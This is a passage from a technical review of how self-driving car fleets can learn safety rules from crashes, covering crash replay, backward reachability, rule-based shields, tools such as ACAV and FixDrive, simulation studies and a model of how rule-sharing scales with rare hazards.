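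*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated crash in which the car's last decision was correct. The car was running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. About three and a half seconds before the collision, near an intersection, it decided to overtake one vehicle because it had wrongly predicted the path of another. Once it predicted that path correctly, it chose to give way, but by then it was travelling at 39 kilometres per hour and was less than 14 metres from the other vehicle. Stopping from that speed takes almost 20 metres if a slippery road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared.

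### Replaying the crash with a different action

One way to find the mistake is to replay the crash in a simulator. The analyst steps back from the collision one decision at a time and tries the alternatives at each. The mistake lies in the first decision the analyst reaches where some alternative avoids the crash.

Changing a single action may not be enough. If the car in the tunnel had held its speed all the way into the lorry, braking once at 65 metres and then continuing as recorded would still end in a crash, so the simulator has to try different later actions too. With five actions per decision, there are 625 possible sequences over four seconds and almost ten million over ten seconds. A good driving policy can choose the later actions instead, but then the replay only tests whether that policy could have avoided the crash.

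*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a replay of this kind. The simulator sets up the scene from the recorded trajectories, then changes the automated car's state or decision while the other vehicle continues along its recorded path. The method grades each result by the smallest time to collision. Zero counts as a crash and anything above that, up to 0.5, as a near-crash, so an alternative that barely avoids the impact isn't classed as safe.

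Keeping the other vehicle on its recorded path is a serious simplification. If the automated car brakes earlier in the replay, a real driver behind it would probably brake too, but the recorded one drives straight into it. The action the car should have taken would then fail in the replay, and an alternative that would have made another driver swerve can pass.

A replay also needs an accurate reconstruction. An operator has detailed logs of its own crashes, but it has to learn about other people's crashes from written reports. In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) turned US crash reports into 52 simulated scenarios. Their software takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, and a language model infers the vehicles' initial state from the road geometry and the manoeuvres before the crash. These scenarios are useful for testing whether a driving system can handle a similar situation, but they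 are weaker evidence about who did what wrong, because small errors in the reconstruction can shift the blame. At decision 2 in the tunnel, for example, a car whose true speed was 25 metres per second could not stop in 40 metres. If the reconstruction puts its speed at 20 metres per second, it needs only 30 metres to stop, and the crash still looks avoidable.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that narrows down the cause by rerunning a scenario with changes to the software and the physical conditions, not only the car's actions. ROCAS needs a scenario that engineers can replay. The paper develops an alternative for heavy vehicles, in which several AI agents rank possible causes using only the recording of the incident.

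### Calculating which states are doomed

Backward reachability finds every doomed state in advance, including those no car has visited. It starts with the set of crash states and works outwards:

U₀ = all crash states

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ, plus every state in which all available actions lead into Uₖ

The calculation repeats the second step until the set stops growing. In the tunnel, the first round adds states such as being less than 5 metres from the lorry at 10 metres per second, because the car would hit the lorry even if it slowed to 5 metres per second. The next rounds add being less than 15 metres away at 15 metres per second, less than 30 metres at 20, and less than 50 metres at 25.

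The doomed set gives a rule that forbids any action leading into it. At 25 metres per second, a car that slows down needs 50 metres. Holding speed uses 25 metres and leaves the car needing another 50, for a total of 75. Speeding up uses 30 metres and leaves it needing another 75, for a total of 105. At 65 metres from the obstacle, the rule therefore forbids both holding speed and speeding up. The rule identifies the mistake in the log and also covers every other approach to a stationary obstacle in the lane. If the model of the car and the road is correct, the rule forbids no safe actions.

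Like the precomputed tables described earlier, this calculation needs a correct model, and the number of states quickly becomes too large to handle. Engineers therefore have to reduce the problem to a few quantities, such as a gap and two speeds, and the result can't account for anything they leave out. Such a model would have missed the intersection crash unless it included how one vehicle pushes another.

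Shperberg and colleagues propose the less demanding approach of running a simulator backwards from the crash to the mistake, but they don't give a procedure. Simulators normally calculate the next state from the current one, and many earlier states can lead to the same later state, so in practice this probably means running the simulator forward repeatedly from earlier and earlier points in the log.

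### Chance, blame and missed objects

Both methods become harder to use when the same action can have different results. In the earlier example of a merge into a tight gap, another driver's braking causes a crash one time in a thousand. After such a crash, a single replay would almost certainly show the merge succeeding. An analyst would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

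Backward reachability can replace the doomed set with a probability. Let V(s) be the lowest chance of a crash that the car can achieve from state s:

V(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where V is 1 for a crash, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. When the car takes an action, the expected value of V afterwards minus V(s) measures how bad the choice was. The rest of the change is luck. If waiting was perfectly safe, merging was a mistake of size 0.001, and the other 0.999 came from the other driver's braking. That still leaves the question of where to set the threshold, and the risk can build up through several small mistakes, none of which passes it.

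Human investigators face the same problem with less information. They see the one merge that ended in a crash but not the 999 that didn't, so they can easily write a rule that is too strict.

A car can be blameless in a crash it could have avoided. When the learning car braked and the vehicle behind hit it, Shperberg and colleagues didn't blame the learning car, but they still counted its braking as a mistake because it should avoid a collision if it can. This is reasonable up to a point, but replay and backward reachability search for any way to avoid the crash, however odd. A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light could have avoided the crash by running the light or taking a different street. Somebody has to restrict the search to legal and sensible alternatives.

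An investigator who starts with blame may find that the other driver broke the law and write no rule, even if the automated car had time to avoid the crash. *CrashAgent* (2025) treats blame separately from how the car could have avoided the crash. It uses AI models to rebuild scenes from US crash reports, assigns responsibility, and then generates a version in which the automated car behaves differently and avoids the collision. The paper supports the last two steps only with worked examples, including one of a vehicle hitting a deer, so it doesn't show how often they give the right result.

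Perception errors cause the most trouble for a rule-based shield. Suppose the car in the tunnel held its speed because its sensors reported an empty road. A replay of what the car perceived contains no lorry and no crash, and calculating the doomed states from those readings gives the same wrong answer. An investigator with video or a damaged lorry can see what happened, but may still write a useless rule. A rule that sets a minimum distance to stationary vehicles does nothing when the software doesn't detect the vehicle. Engineers must either fix the perception software or base the rule on something the car can observe, such as poor visibility.

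Even finding the right part of the software can be hard. *From Ambiguous Tickets* cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, which found that failures often involved communication between several components, even when the fix changed only one file.

### What the mistake analyst did in 2022

In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues assign all of these problems to the mistake analyst. After every action, the analyst receives the action, the new state and a signal that is 1 if something unsafe has happened. After a collision, it examines the whole trajectory, identifies the mistake and returns a set of rules that meets the two requirements described earlier.

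The analyst in the experiments was a co-author of the paper. When a simulated car crashed during training, the software paused training and sent the co-author the trajectory and a video of the episode. The co-author wrote rules as Python code or as formulas in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements using "and", "or" and "not". The software added the rules to the rule database and resumed training. It also counted how often each rule blocked an action, to estimate how common each type of mistake was.

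This was much easier than investigating a real crash. The trajectory contained the exact positions and speeds of the vehicles, so perception errors played no part. The analyst also knew that each braking action removed 5 metres per second and that every vehicle was 6 metres long, and could write these numbers directly into rules largely based on RSS.

The study also had only one analyst, who belonged to the research team, so it can't show whether another expert would have found the same mistakes or written equally general rules. Comparing several analysts working from the same videos would have tested this with little extra work.

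Shperberg and colleagues defend using an expert by pointing out that specialists already investigate aircraft accidents and crashes involving automated cars. US investigators have also looked into robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. Shperberg and colleagues expect the expert's work to shrink exponentially as new mistakes become scarce, though that depends on how many rare hazards exist. A simulator can pause while the expert works, but a real fleet keeps driving unless its operator stops it. If an investigation takes a week and a thousand cars each drive 100 miles a day, the fleet covers 700,000 miles before it gets the new rule.

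### Software that looks for the cause

An automated analyst would have to find the mistake and write the rule. ACAV tries to find the mistake. It divides a recording of the messages between the parts of the driving software into frames of 0.08 seconds. It discards the frames that seem unrelated to the crash, then checks the rest against conditions based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws, such as not overtaking near an intersection.

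For each suspicious frame, ACAV compares the car's plan with what happened next. It plots the planned distance along the road against time and marks where other vehicles would block the way, once using the car's predictions and once using the vehicles' recorded later movements. If the plan clears the predicted blocks but runs into a real one, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right and the plan still runs into a block, the planning was at fault. If the plan was safe but the car didn't follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

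Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on 110 simulated Apollo crashes, and it found causes in 103 (94%). Cutting the recordings removed 62% of the frames but kept 94% of the critical ones. The success rate for finding causes is less impressive than it looks, because all the crashes took place in rain or snow and ACAV listed "vehicle out-of-control" as a cause in all 103. A tool that always reported that cause would have had the same success rate. The researchers checked the reports by watching the recordings, but nobody outside the team did.

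Their second test is better evidence. They put eight known faults into Apollo, such as overtaking any vehicle nearby or driving fast close to others, and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV had to identify the right fault as the main cause, which it assumed was the one that lasted longest. It did so in 1,064 cases, or 88%, including 96% of cases with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults. It never identified a fault in a recording that didn't contain it.

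These crashes were new to the tool, but the faults were artificial and permanent, which probably makes them easier to spot than an unusual error that happens once. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that injected faults differ from real ones. They also excluded crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and say the tool may not handle them well. None of ACAV's five types of cause covers an object that the sensors missed. ACAV doesn't write rules, and a cause it identifies, such as "wrong trajectory prediction", isn't yet a mistake in the sense used here, because ACAV doesn't check when the crash became unavoidable.

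Language models can also look for causes, but their answers depend heavily on the question. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model video from six directions and the car's planned path, and asks whether the cause of the collision lay in the foreground, the background or the weather. The model answers yes or no with a confidence score, then gives a description. The prompt states that the planning system failed, so the model isn't free to conclude that another driver caused the crash. An answer of "weather" would also tell an analyst very little about which action to forbid.

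### Rules learned from failures or from good driving

For the second job, Shperberg and colleagues suggested program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that fits a set of examples. They left this to future work and said it is hard to capture a whole class of mistakes from one or a few crashes without causing false alarms. The tunnel crash, for example, would fit a rule against holding speed at 25 metres per second, a rule against holding speed within 65 metres of anything, or a rule requiring a three-second gap to stationary vehicles. Choosing between these rules requires more examples, including safe ones.

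Nikonova and colleagues' rule-inferring system does something similar in simple games. It stores every state and action that led to immediate death. It describes each state by the positions of nearby objects, such as "a car is close by to the north". A program called Popper searches for logical rules that explain the deaths, such as "if a car is close by to the north, don't move up". The system then replaces any action that breaks a rule with a random one that doesn't.

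Nikonova and colleagues tested their program on 900 altered levels of a road-crossing game, 200 altered levels of a game about avoiding holes in ice, and four levels of Super Mario Bros. On the road-crossing levels, its performance dropped only slightly and soon recovered, while the performance of two standard learning programs dropped sharply and hadn't recovered after 1,000 attempts. On new Mario levels, the rules gave little protection at first, although the program still learned faster than the others. The program hadn't seen these levels before, but it kept learning and changing its rules while it played them. The researchers report scores but not how often a rule blocked a safe action.

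The system has three drawbacks for analysing a fleet's mistakes. To filter out flukes, it ignores any situation that has caused fewer than ten deaths, so a fleet would need ten crashes of the same kind before the system considered them. It considers only the action immediately before a death, so in the tunnel it would learn not to brake five metres from a lorry. And when its score drops, it discards its stored failures and starts learning the rules again, so it can repeat old mistakes. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge the last two drawbacks and suggest remedies.

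*Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, relied mainly on handwritten rules, which the group found slow and cumbersome to write. It also reports a short experiment on the same road-crossing game, in which learned rules sped up training about as much as handwritten ones. The game has only a few actions and a fixed set of dangers, so the result is weak evidence about real traffic.

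A fleet could also learn rules from good driving, which would avoid the need for crashes. Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, recorded 15,000 steps of expert behaviour in simple control tasks, with trained programs as the experts. They then used a decision tree to find patterns of the form "in states like this, the expert does that", and a safety layer made a beginner follow them. On CartPole, a task about balancing a pole on a cart, a beginner acting at random scored between 8 and 95. With the full set of rules, its score sometimes matched the expert's and fell to about 167 at worst.

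To keep the rule set short, Müller and colleagues accept a rule only if it applies to more than 0.5% of the recorded steps and the expert took the same action in at least 95% of the steps it covers. Both limits are a problem for safety. The first excludes any hazard that appears in fewer than 75 of the 15,000 steps, and these rare hazards are where a fleet would most need rules. The second allows rules that contradict what the expert did in up to 5% of the states they cover. The method assumes that everything the expert did was safe, so overriding those actions is a false alarm by its own standard. Even actions that an expert would not take are often harmless.

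### Language models that write driving rules

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an automated mistake analyst. The tool takes a driving log and a formal statement of the requirement the car broke, such as a traffic law or "no collision", and scores how close the car was at each moment to breaking it. For a collision, the score is roughly the distance in metres to the nearest object. The tool picks out the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, which is the first time the score falls to 15.

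FixDrive then gives GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones now outperform, pictures of both moments, the requirement, the weather and the car's normal settings. The model writes a short program in µDrive, a language for driving rules, and the simulator reruns the scenario with the program in place. The whole process takes less than 15 minutes and costs about eight cents per attempt.

The tool's success depends heavily on choosing a near-miss moment far enough before the crash. With a threshold of 1, it failed in four of eight scenarios because both pictures showed the car already in trouble. In one of the crashes, only a threshold of 15 worked. At lower values the car was already in the other vehicle's way, and at 20 it hadn't started its turn. However, using a threshold doesn't test what caused a crash. The researchers also chose 15 using the same eight scenarios on which they report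 their results, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The FixDrive paper compares its method with *REDriver* (2024), an older tool that doesn't learn new rules from incidents. REDriver checks each planned trajectory against a traffic law before the car follows it. If the plan comes too close to a violation, the tool calculates which planned quantity most affects that margin and changes it. In one worked example, it moves the planned position 7.7 metres further back from a stop line. REDriver relies on the car's own predictions about other vehicles.

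| What Apollo did wrong | Runs passed by Apollo alone | Runs passed with REDriver | FixDrive programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to yield on a green light and crashed | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Failed to yield at a stop sign and crashed | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
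| Drove too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandled a traffic jam at a junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The last column gives the share of 20 generated programs that fixed the problem, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. That share averages 51%. The researchers then selected the program that succeeded most often, and it passed every run. When the model received a written description instead of the pictures, the average fell to 18%.

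About half of the programs failed, so the mistake analyst relies heavily on the simulator to reject bad ones. Generating 20 programs costs $1.60, and even at a success rate of 15% there is a 96% chance that at least one works. Testing many programs this way is a good use of an unreliable generator, provided that the crash can be replayed accurately. However, the 100% pass rate is for programs that were selected and tested on the same scenario.

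In the green-light crash, REDriver failed because Apollo had predicted that the other vehicle wouldn't get in its way. The FixDrive program changed several distances whenever a vehicle was less than 10 metres ahead, including a following distance of 10 metres and a yielding distance of 15. This rule is more general than a corrected trajectory, but it adjusts the planner's settings and forbids nothing, so it lacks the guarantee that a shield gives. The program also contained a second rule, about where to stop for a red light, although the light had been green. A reviewer would want to know why it was there, since an unnecessary rule could cause trouble later.

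To test unseen cases, Sun and colleagues applied all 22 of their repair programs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car finished 253 of them, up from 244 with Apollo alone, and had eight accidents, down from nine. It finished every scenario that Apollo alone had finished and had no new accidents. It also spent less time standing still, so the programs didn't make it too cautious. The paper doesn't count false alarms, which would be hard to define for rules that only change settings.

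This tests for side effects, but it provides little evidence about preventing new crashes, because there were only nine accidents to prevent and the researchers attribute the eight that remained to other road users. It also can't rule out rare harm. No new accidents occurred in the 260 scenarios that had been accident-free, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would be far too high for a fleet.

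*ADReFT* (2025), which trains a model to repair driving decisions as they are made, measures this harm more directly. It reports the percentage of previously successful scenarios in which a repair introduces a new violation. This measure would be more useful for a safety rule than a count of false alarms, because blocking a safe action matters most when it leads to something dangerous.

Language models can also revise existing rules. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) starts from cases where a rule's result conflicts with how a driving system behaved. The model rewrites the testable rule within a fixed grammar, while the safety requirement behind it stays the same. A fleet operator could use this method to correct a rule that keeps raising false alarms, but some of those alarms may have been right. For example, the RSS rule forbids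 speeding up 30 metres behind a van, even though the van usually doesn't brake. Rewriting the rule to fit the drives where the van didn't brake would remove the protection the car needs when it does.

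## What the simulation experiments measured

Most of the direct evidence that a fleet can learn from its own catastrophes comes from two 2022 studies by Shperberg and colleagues, one in a grid world and one on simulated roads. Both studies measured how much reward the agents earned and how often they made catastrophic mistakes.

### A grid with hidden lava

In the grid world, LavaGrid, an agent has to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The walls stay the same, but at the start of each episode, or attempt, the program may cover some tiles with lava. Stepping on lava ends the episode. The probability of lava rises exponentially along the best route to the goal, so lava is most common where a good agent would walk. Even so, about 94% of episodes contain no lava.

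The three types of lava are red (94%), blue (5%) and purple (1%). There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, which is what 42 tiles would give if each could hold any one of the three types or none. A few arrangements come up repeatedly, and nearly all the others never do. This models the long tail of driving situations.

Shperberg and colleagues also made it impossible to generalise from one hazard to another. The agent sees a 5-by-5 window of tiles and knows where the goal is, but it can't see lava. It receives only a code for the current arrangement, and all arrangements with a probability below 2 in 100 million share one code. An agent that steps on lava on one tile therefore learns nothing about lava on the next. The researchers compare the two hazards to a dog running in front of a car and a patch of ice. This set-up suits a table very well, because the common states recur exactly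 and methods that can spot similarities gain nothing from them.

Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping on lava costs 1,000. Every other step costs up to one point, depending on the distance to the goal. (The paper prints this step reward without a minus sign, but agents that hardly moved ended with negative totals, so it is presumably a penalty.)

The researchers added the table to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They called the result ShieldPPO, ran it five times, and compared it with plain PPO and three algorithms designed for safety: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC).

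| Algorithm | How it handles safety | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldPPO | Blocks recorded mistakes | The best route |
| PPO | Only through the reward | Usually to stand still, but the best route in some runs |
| CPO | Applies a cost limit at every policy update | A good route, but not the best |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty on costs during training | A poor policy with a negative total |
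| WCSAC | Limits the cost of the worst outcomes | To stand almost still |

WCSAC made the fewest mistakes because it almost never moved, whether it was set to be cautious or bold. The researchers measured mistakes per step, so each step an agent spent standing still also lowered its rate.

Standing still can be a sensible response to these rewards. An agent that always took the same route and met lava on it in 6% of episodes would lose an average of 60 points per episode to lava and gain about 9 from reaching the goal. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that PPO kept repeating mistakes until it learned from the penalties not to move. ShieldPPO made each common mistake once and could then keep walking.

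Every algorithm except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. ShieldPPO never did, but a table of past mistakes guarantees this when states recur exactly. The reward result is more informative. The agent still explored enough to find the best route, although blocking actions could have prevented this.

In another experiment, the goal could be in any of three corners and each of the 42 tiles had a 0.5% chance of lava, so about 19% of episodes would contain some. All the other algorithms learned not to move. ShieldPPO found the best policy after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 in the worst run. Lava is dangerous wherever the agent is going, so the table stayed useful when the goal changed. This supports the argument for keeping safety separate from the task, although they are easy to separate in a grid with fixed walls.

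### Six driving tasks

The road study used the highway-env simulator. At the start of each episode, the software picked one of six tasks with equal probability: driving on a highway, merging into another lane, responding to a vehicle merging into the car's lane, turning left at an intersection, driving on a two-way road, or making a U-turn. It also varied the positions, starting speeds and behaviour of the other vehicles. The car could take the five actions described earlier, and every collision counted as a catastrophe.

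Shperberg and colleagues tested seven algorithms five times each: PPO, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a very large penalty for collisions, PPO with a table of mistakes, PPO with a trained classifier and PPO with a rule database.

The rule-based agent did best overall. Its collision rate quickly fell to almost zero, and it learned faster and ended with higher rewards than plain PPO. The table, which matches only exact repeats, did no better than plain PPO. The classifier beat plain PPO in most tasks, on both reward and collisions. The large collision penalty worked badly, in some tasks worse than plain PPO, and PPO-Lagrangian usually had low rewards and still crashed often.

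CPO matched the rule-based agent on the highway but earned less reward than any other algorithm at the intersection. On the two-way road, it settled on a policy that always hit oncoming vehicles. The cost limit was 0.01, so a policy that always crashes is a failure of training and is little evidence of what a cost limit can achieve. All these results appear as curves, without a table of collision counts, so it is hard to tell how large the differences were.

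The five runs required 28 different rules between them, and each run required 24 to 26. Most rules were added in the first 40,000 steps, and about four per run were added later, after rarer mistakes that appear as isolated spikes in the collision rate. Even with only six tasks, each run ended without two to four of the rules that other runs had required. Its agent could still have crashed in ways the researchers had seen in those other runs, unless its own rules happened to cover the same mistakes.

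One of the crashes was the intersection collision described earlier, which no RSS rule covered. Shperberg and colleagues use it to argue that nobody can write all the safety rules in advance. The missing rule, to be cautious whenever other vehicles seem about to collide, is easy to state once somebody has seen the crash.

The example shows that RSS is incomplete. It is weaker evidence that a fleet has to crash to find the gaps, since this crash happened in a simulator. A company could look for similar cases in simulation before any car encountered one on the road.

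### Ten agents with one shield

The fleet experiments in both studies compared ten agents that shared a shield with ten that each built their own and ten that had none.

In LavaGrid, the agents with a shared table found the best route about ten times faster than those with separate tables. Shperberg and colleagues report that the agents sharing a table also made fewer mistakes as a group. The agents without a shield didn't find even a reasonably good route. On the simulated roads, sharing the rules cut the total number of mistakes almost tenfold compared with separate rule databases, but it didn't noticeably speed up learning.

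Shperberg and colleagues attribute this difference to how long the driving itself takes to learn. On the roads, an agent discovers most of its mistakes long before it has a good policy for all six tasks, so discovering them sooner saves little time. In LavaGrid, the walk to the goal is simple, and the lava penalties are probably the main obstacle to learning it.

The tenfold cut in mistakes is close to what the researchers predicted, and it matches a simple calculation. If an agent needs about 25 rules and has to crash once for each, ten agents will crash about 250 times with separate databases and about 25 times with a shared one. The reduction is this large because every agent meets nearly all the same hazards, so it may be smaller for hazards that most cars never meet.

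### How fair the road comparison was

Only the rule-based agent received rules written by a person, the co-author who acted as mistake analyst. The other agents had to learn a safe following distance from rewards, costs or examples of collisions. The gap between the rule-based agent and the others therefore mainly supports the uncontroversial claim that good driving rules prevent crashes.

The paper doesn't report a comparison between two agents that both start with all the RSS rules, where only one adds new rules after each crash. The difference in their number of crashes would have measured the benefit of learning from crashes. That difference might have been small, because RSS already covers most of the mistakes, but it would have included crashes like the one at the intersection.

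Comparing the classifier with plain PPO is fairer because neither agent had an expert's help. The classifier did better in most tasks, which is modest evidence that a car can learn a useful shield from its own collisions.

Repeating the experiment five times also provides weaker evidence about the rules than about the learning algorithm, because the same co-author supplied the rules each time and had already seen most of the mistakes by the end of the first run. The paper doesn't report how often the rules blocked a safe action, but the high rewards suggest that such false alarms did little harm in this simulator.

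Some of the safety baselines might have done better with different training. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a grid where an agent has to cross five tiles of cold river to reach its goal. With a limit of five river tiles, just enough to cross, both algorithms learned to stay at the start. When the researchers began with a looser limit and tightened it during training, both learned to cross.

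Tightening the limit on a fixed schedule failed on a second grid, where the limit was one river tile and a dry route was available. Agents trained this way kept to a route that broke the limit, while agents trained with the strict limit from the start found the dry route. A schedule that adapted to the agent's progress worked on both grids. In a harder benchmark with a simulated wheeled robot, Shperberg and colleagues found that the adaptive schedule raised CPO's final reward by 15% to 80% and PPO-Lagrangian's by 40% to 900%, with a similar amount of unsafe behavior.

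A cost-limited agent may stand still because it never explored enough to find a safe way forward. The 2022 road study used a strict limit throughout training. Starting with a looser limit and tightening it later might have narrowed the gap in reward, but it would not have met the aim of never repeating a mistake, since a looser limit permits more mistakes early in training.

The simulator also made the task easier than real driving by giving the agents exact positions and speeds and carrying out their commands without error. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the more detailed driving simulator CARLA, warns that tests often ignore errors in steering and braking and so overestimate safety margins. It adds that long intervals between decisions can hide failures that depend on timing. Both warnings apply here, because the car's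 main actions were changing lane and changing speed by 5 metres per second.

### Later tests of shields and growing rule sets

Later experiments have tested parts of the 2022 proposal under different conditions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a grid with lava, but computes the shield in advance from a model of the grid. The shielded agents kept away from the lava and earned high rewards early in training, with few safety violations. An agent without a shield also earned a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training. These results support the LavaGrid finding that a shield can help an agent learn its task, although these agents didn't have to discover the hazards themselves.

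The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) addresses the assumption that a car always knows the current state by developing shields that handle delayed observations, which it tests in CARLA. It also compares a probabilistic shield with automatic emergency braking in a simulated car park. These shields, too, are built from models rather than from crashes.

*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of a growing rule set. It uses the same road simulator and a very similar set of five actions. When the car meets a situation that its stored rules don't cover well, a language model proposes a new rule, even if nothing has gone wrong. The software predicts what would happen if the car followed the rule, and stores it if its conditions hold throughout the prediction.

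The rule set grew from 88 to 145 rules over 1,000 episodes of highway driving. The system needed the language model for 70% of decisions in the first 250 episodes and 13% in the last 250. The car collided in 5.67% of episodes with the growing rule set, compared with 9.63% when the researchers froze the set at the original 88 rules. Both conditions started with the same rules, which makes this the kind of comparison the 2022 road study lacked. The result supports the idea that adding rules during driving can prevent crashes.

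Producing the 57 new rules took roughly 39,000 proposals, because most repeated a rule already found or failed a check. In an audit, 54 of the 57 were judged consistent with driving guidelines and the other three too specific. When the researchers replaced the language model's rules with handwritten ones, collisions rose to 11.23% of highway episodes. Handwritten rules had removed nearly all collisions in the 2022 study, but the person who wrote them could revise them after every crash.

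Cui and colleagues also tested the system on drone recordings of German traffic, with the software controlling one of the recorded vehicles. That vehicle collided in 6.12% of highway episodes and 9.45% of roundabout episodes, about half as often as with the best competing method. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to it. The researchers describe the traffic as deliberately stressful and say that the collision rates are far from good enough for real use.

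One result bears on sharing rules between places. Rules prepared from the German recordings fitted the simulator so poorly that the car at first needed the language model for 86% of its decisions. After 1,000 episodes of further learning, the collision rate was within about one percentage point of the rate with rules prepared for the simulator. Without further learning, the car's performance did not catch up. When a fleet expands to a new city, many of its old rules might rarely apply there. However, the experiment involved only one car, so it did not measure the benefit of sharing rules between cars. The rules also recommend actions without forbidding any, so the car could repeat a mistake.

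The system was fairly robust to imperfect data. With up to 10% noise in the observations and 5% of frames missing, the share of episodes with a collision rose to at most 8.14%. But the tests didn't include hidden objects or tracking errors, which are harder to handle with a rule than a slightly wrong distance.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested rules with realistic perception. Their agent drives in CARLA using simulated cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A guard checks each command just before it reaches the car, using five fixed rules that cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't.

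The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, over three runs, the guard changed the results as follows:

| Share of unfamiliar routes with | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| A clean finish | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed part of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
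| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

Over 300 drives (three runs of 100 routes), vehicle collisions fell from about 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The falls in collisions with pedestrians (19 to 9) and fixed objects (45 to 23) are more convincing. However, the unguarded agent's scores came from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded agent themselves, so differences between the two sets of runs could account for part of the improvement.

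On the familiar routes, the guard reduced the share of clean finishes from 93.3% to 92.3% because it sometimes slowed the car unnecessarily. It also couldn't correct every bad plan. When the agent steered into the oncoming lane, the rules allowed no command that would keep the car moving, so the guard stopped it there and the benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision.

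## How much sharing gains when hazards are rare

In the 2022 road simulator, sharing rules among ten agents cut mistakes almost tenfold because every agent soon met nearly every hazard. Real cars meet some hazards every day and others once in a billion miles, and a fleet can't learn from a crash that none of its cars has had. The gain from sharing therefore depends on how often a hazard occurs compared with how far the fleet drives.

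### The residual rate

A hazard here is a situation in which the current policy would make a catastrophic mistake. Suppose hazard i turns up with probability pᵢ per mile, independently of the others. Suppose also that the first car to meet it crashes, the mistake analyst writes a perfect rule, every car gets the rule at once, and the hazard never causes another crash. These assumptions all favour the method.

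The chance that the fleet drives one mile without meeting hazard i is 1 − pᵢ. Over m miles the chance is (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is very close to e^(−pᵢm) when pᵢ is small. A hazard that the fleet hasn't met still causes crashes at a rate of pᵢ per mile, and one that it has met causes none. On average, then, hazard i contributes pᵢ · e^(−pᵢm), and adding up all the hazards gives the *residual rate*, the expected number of catastrophes per mile from hazards the fleet has not yet met and fixed:

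R(m) = Σ pᵢ · e^(−pᵢm)

A hazard that turns up once per million miles initially contributes 1 crash per million miles. Its contribution falls to 0.37 after a million fleet miles and to 0.00005 after ten million. A hazard that turns up once per billion miles initially contributes only 0.001 crashes per million miles, but after ten million fleet miles it still contributes 99% of that, about 22 times as much as the more common hazard.

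Every term in the sum shrinks as m grows, so R(m) never rises. Under these assumptions, Shperberg and colleagues are right that the fleet becomes monotonically safer, but the improvement may be small.

For a given mileage m, the term p · e^(−pm) is largest when p = 1/m, where it equals about 0.37/m. The individual hazards that add most to the residual rate are therefore those that turn up about once in the distance the fleet has already driven, and N hazards can't leave a residual rate above 0.37N/m. Nobody knows N for a real road. If a road had only 28 hazards, one for each rule in the 2022 road study, a fleet with 100 million miles behind it would crash at most once every 9.7 million miles on average. With 100,000 hazards, the limit would be one crash every 2,700 miles, which is too high to be reassuring.

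### Ten cars learning alone or together

Suppose n cars split the m miles equally but keep their rules to themselves. Each car drives m/n miles and meets a given hazard with probability 1 − e^(−pm/n), so the expected number of crashes from that hazard is

n(1 − e^(−pm/n))

With a shared database, only the fleet's first encounter ends in a crash, and the expected number is 1 − e^(−pm). For ten cars the results are:

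| Expected encounters across the fleet (pm) | Crashes learning alone | Crashes with sharing | Ratio | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 1.00 | 6.3 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 1.05 | 0.004 |

When pm is 100, each car would meet the hazard about ten times, so sharing saves nine cars from having to discover it themselves. This is the situation in the simulator. When pm is 0.1, probably no car meets the hazard, and if one does, a second encounter is unlikely.

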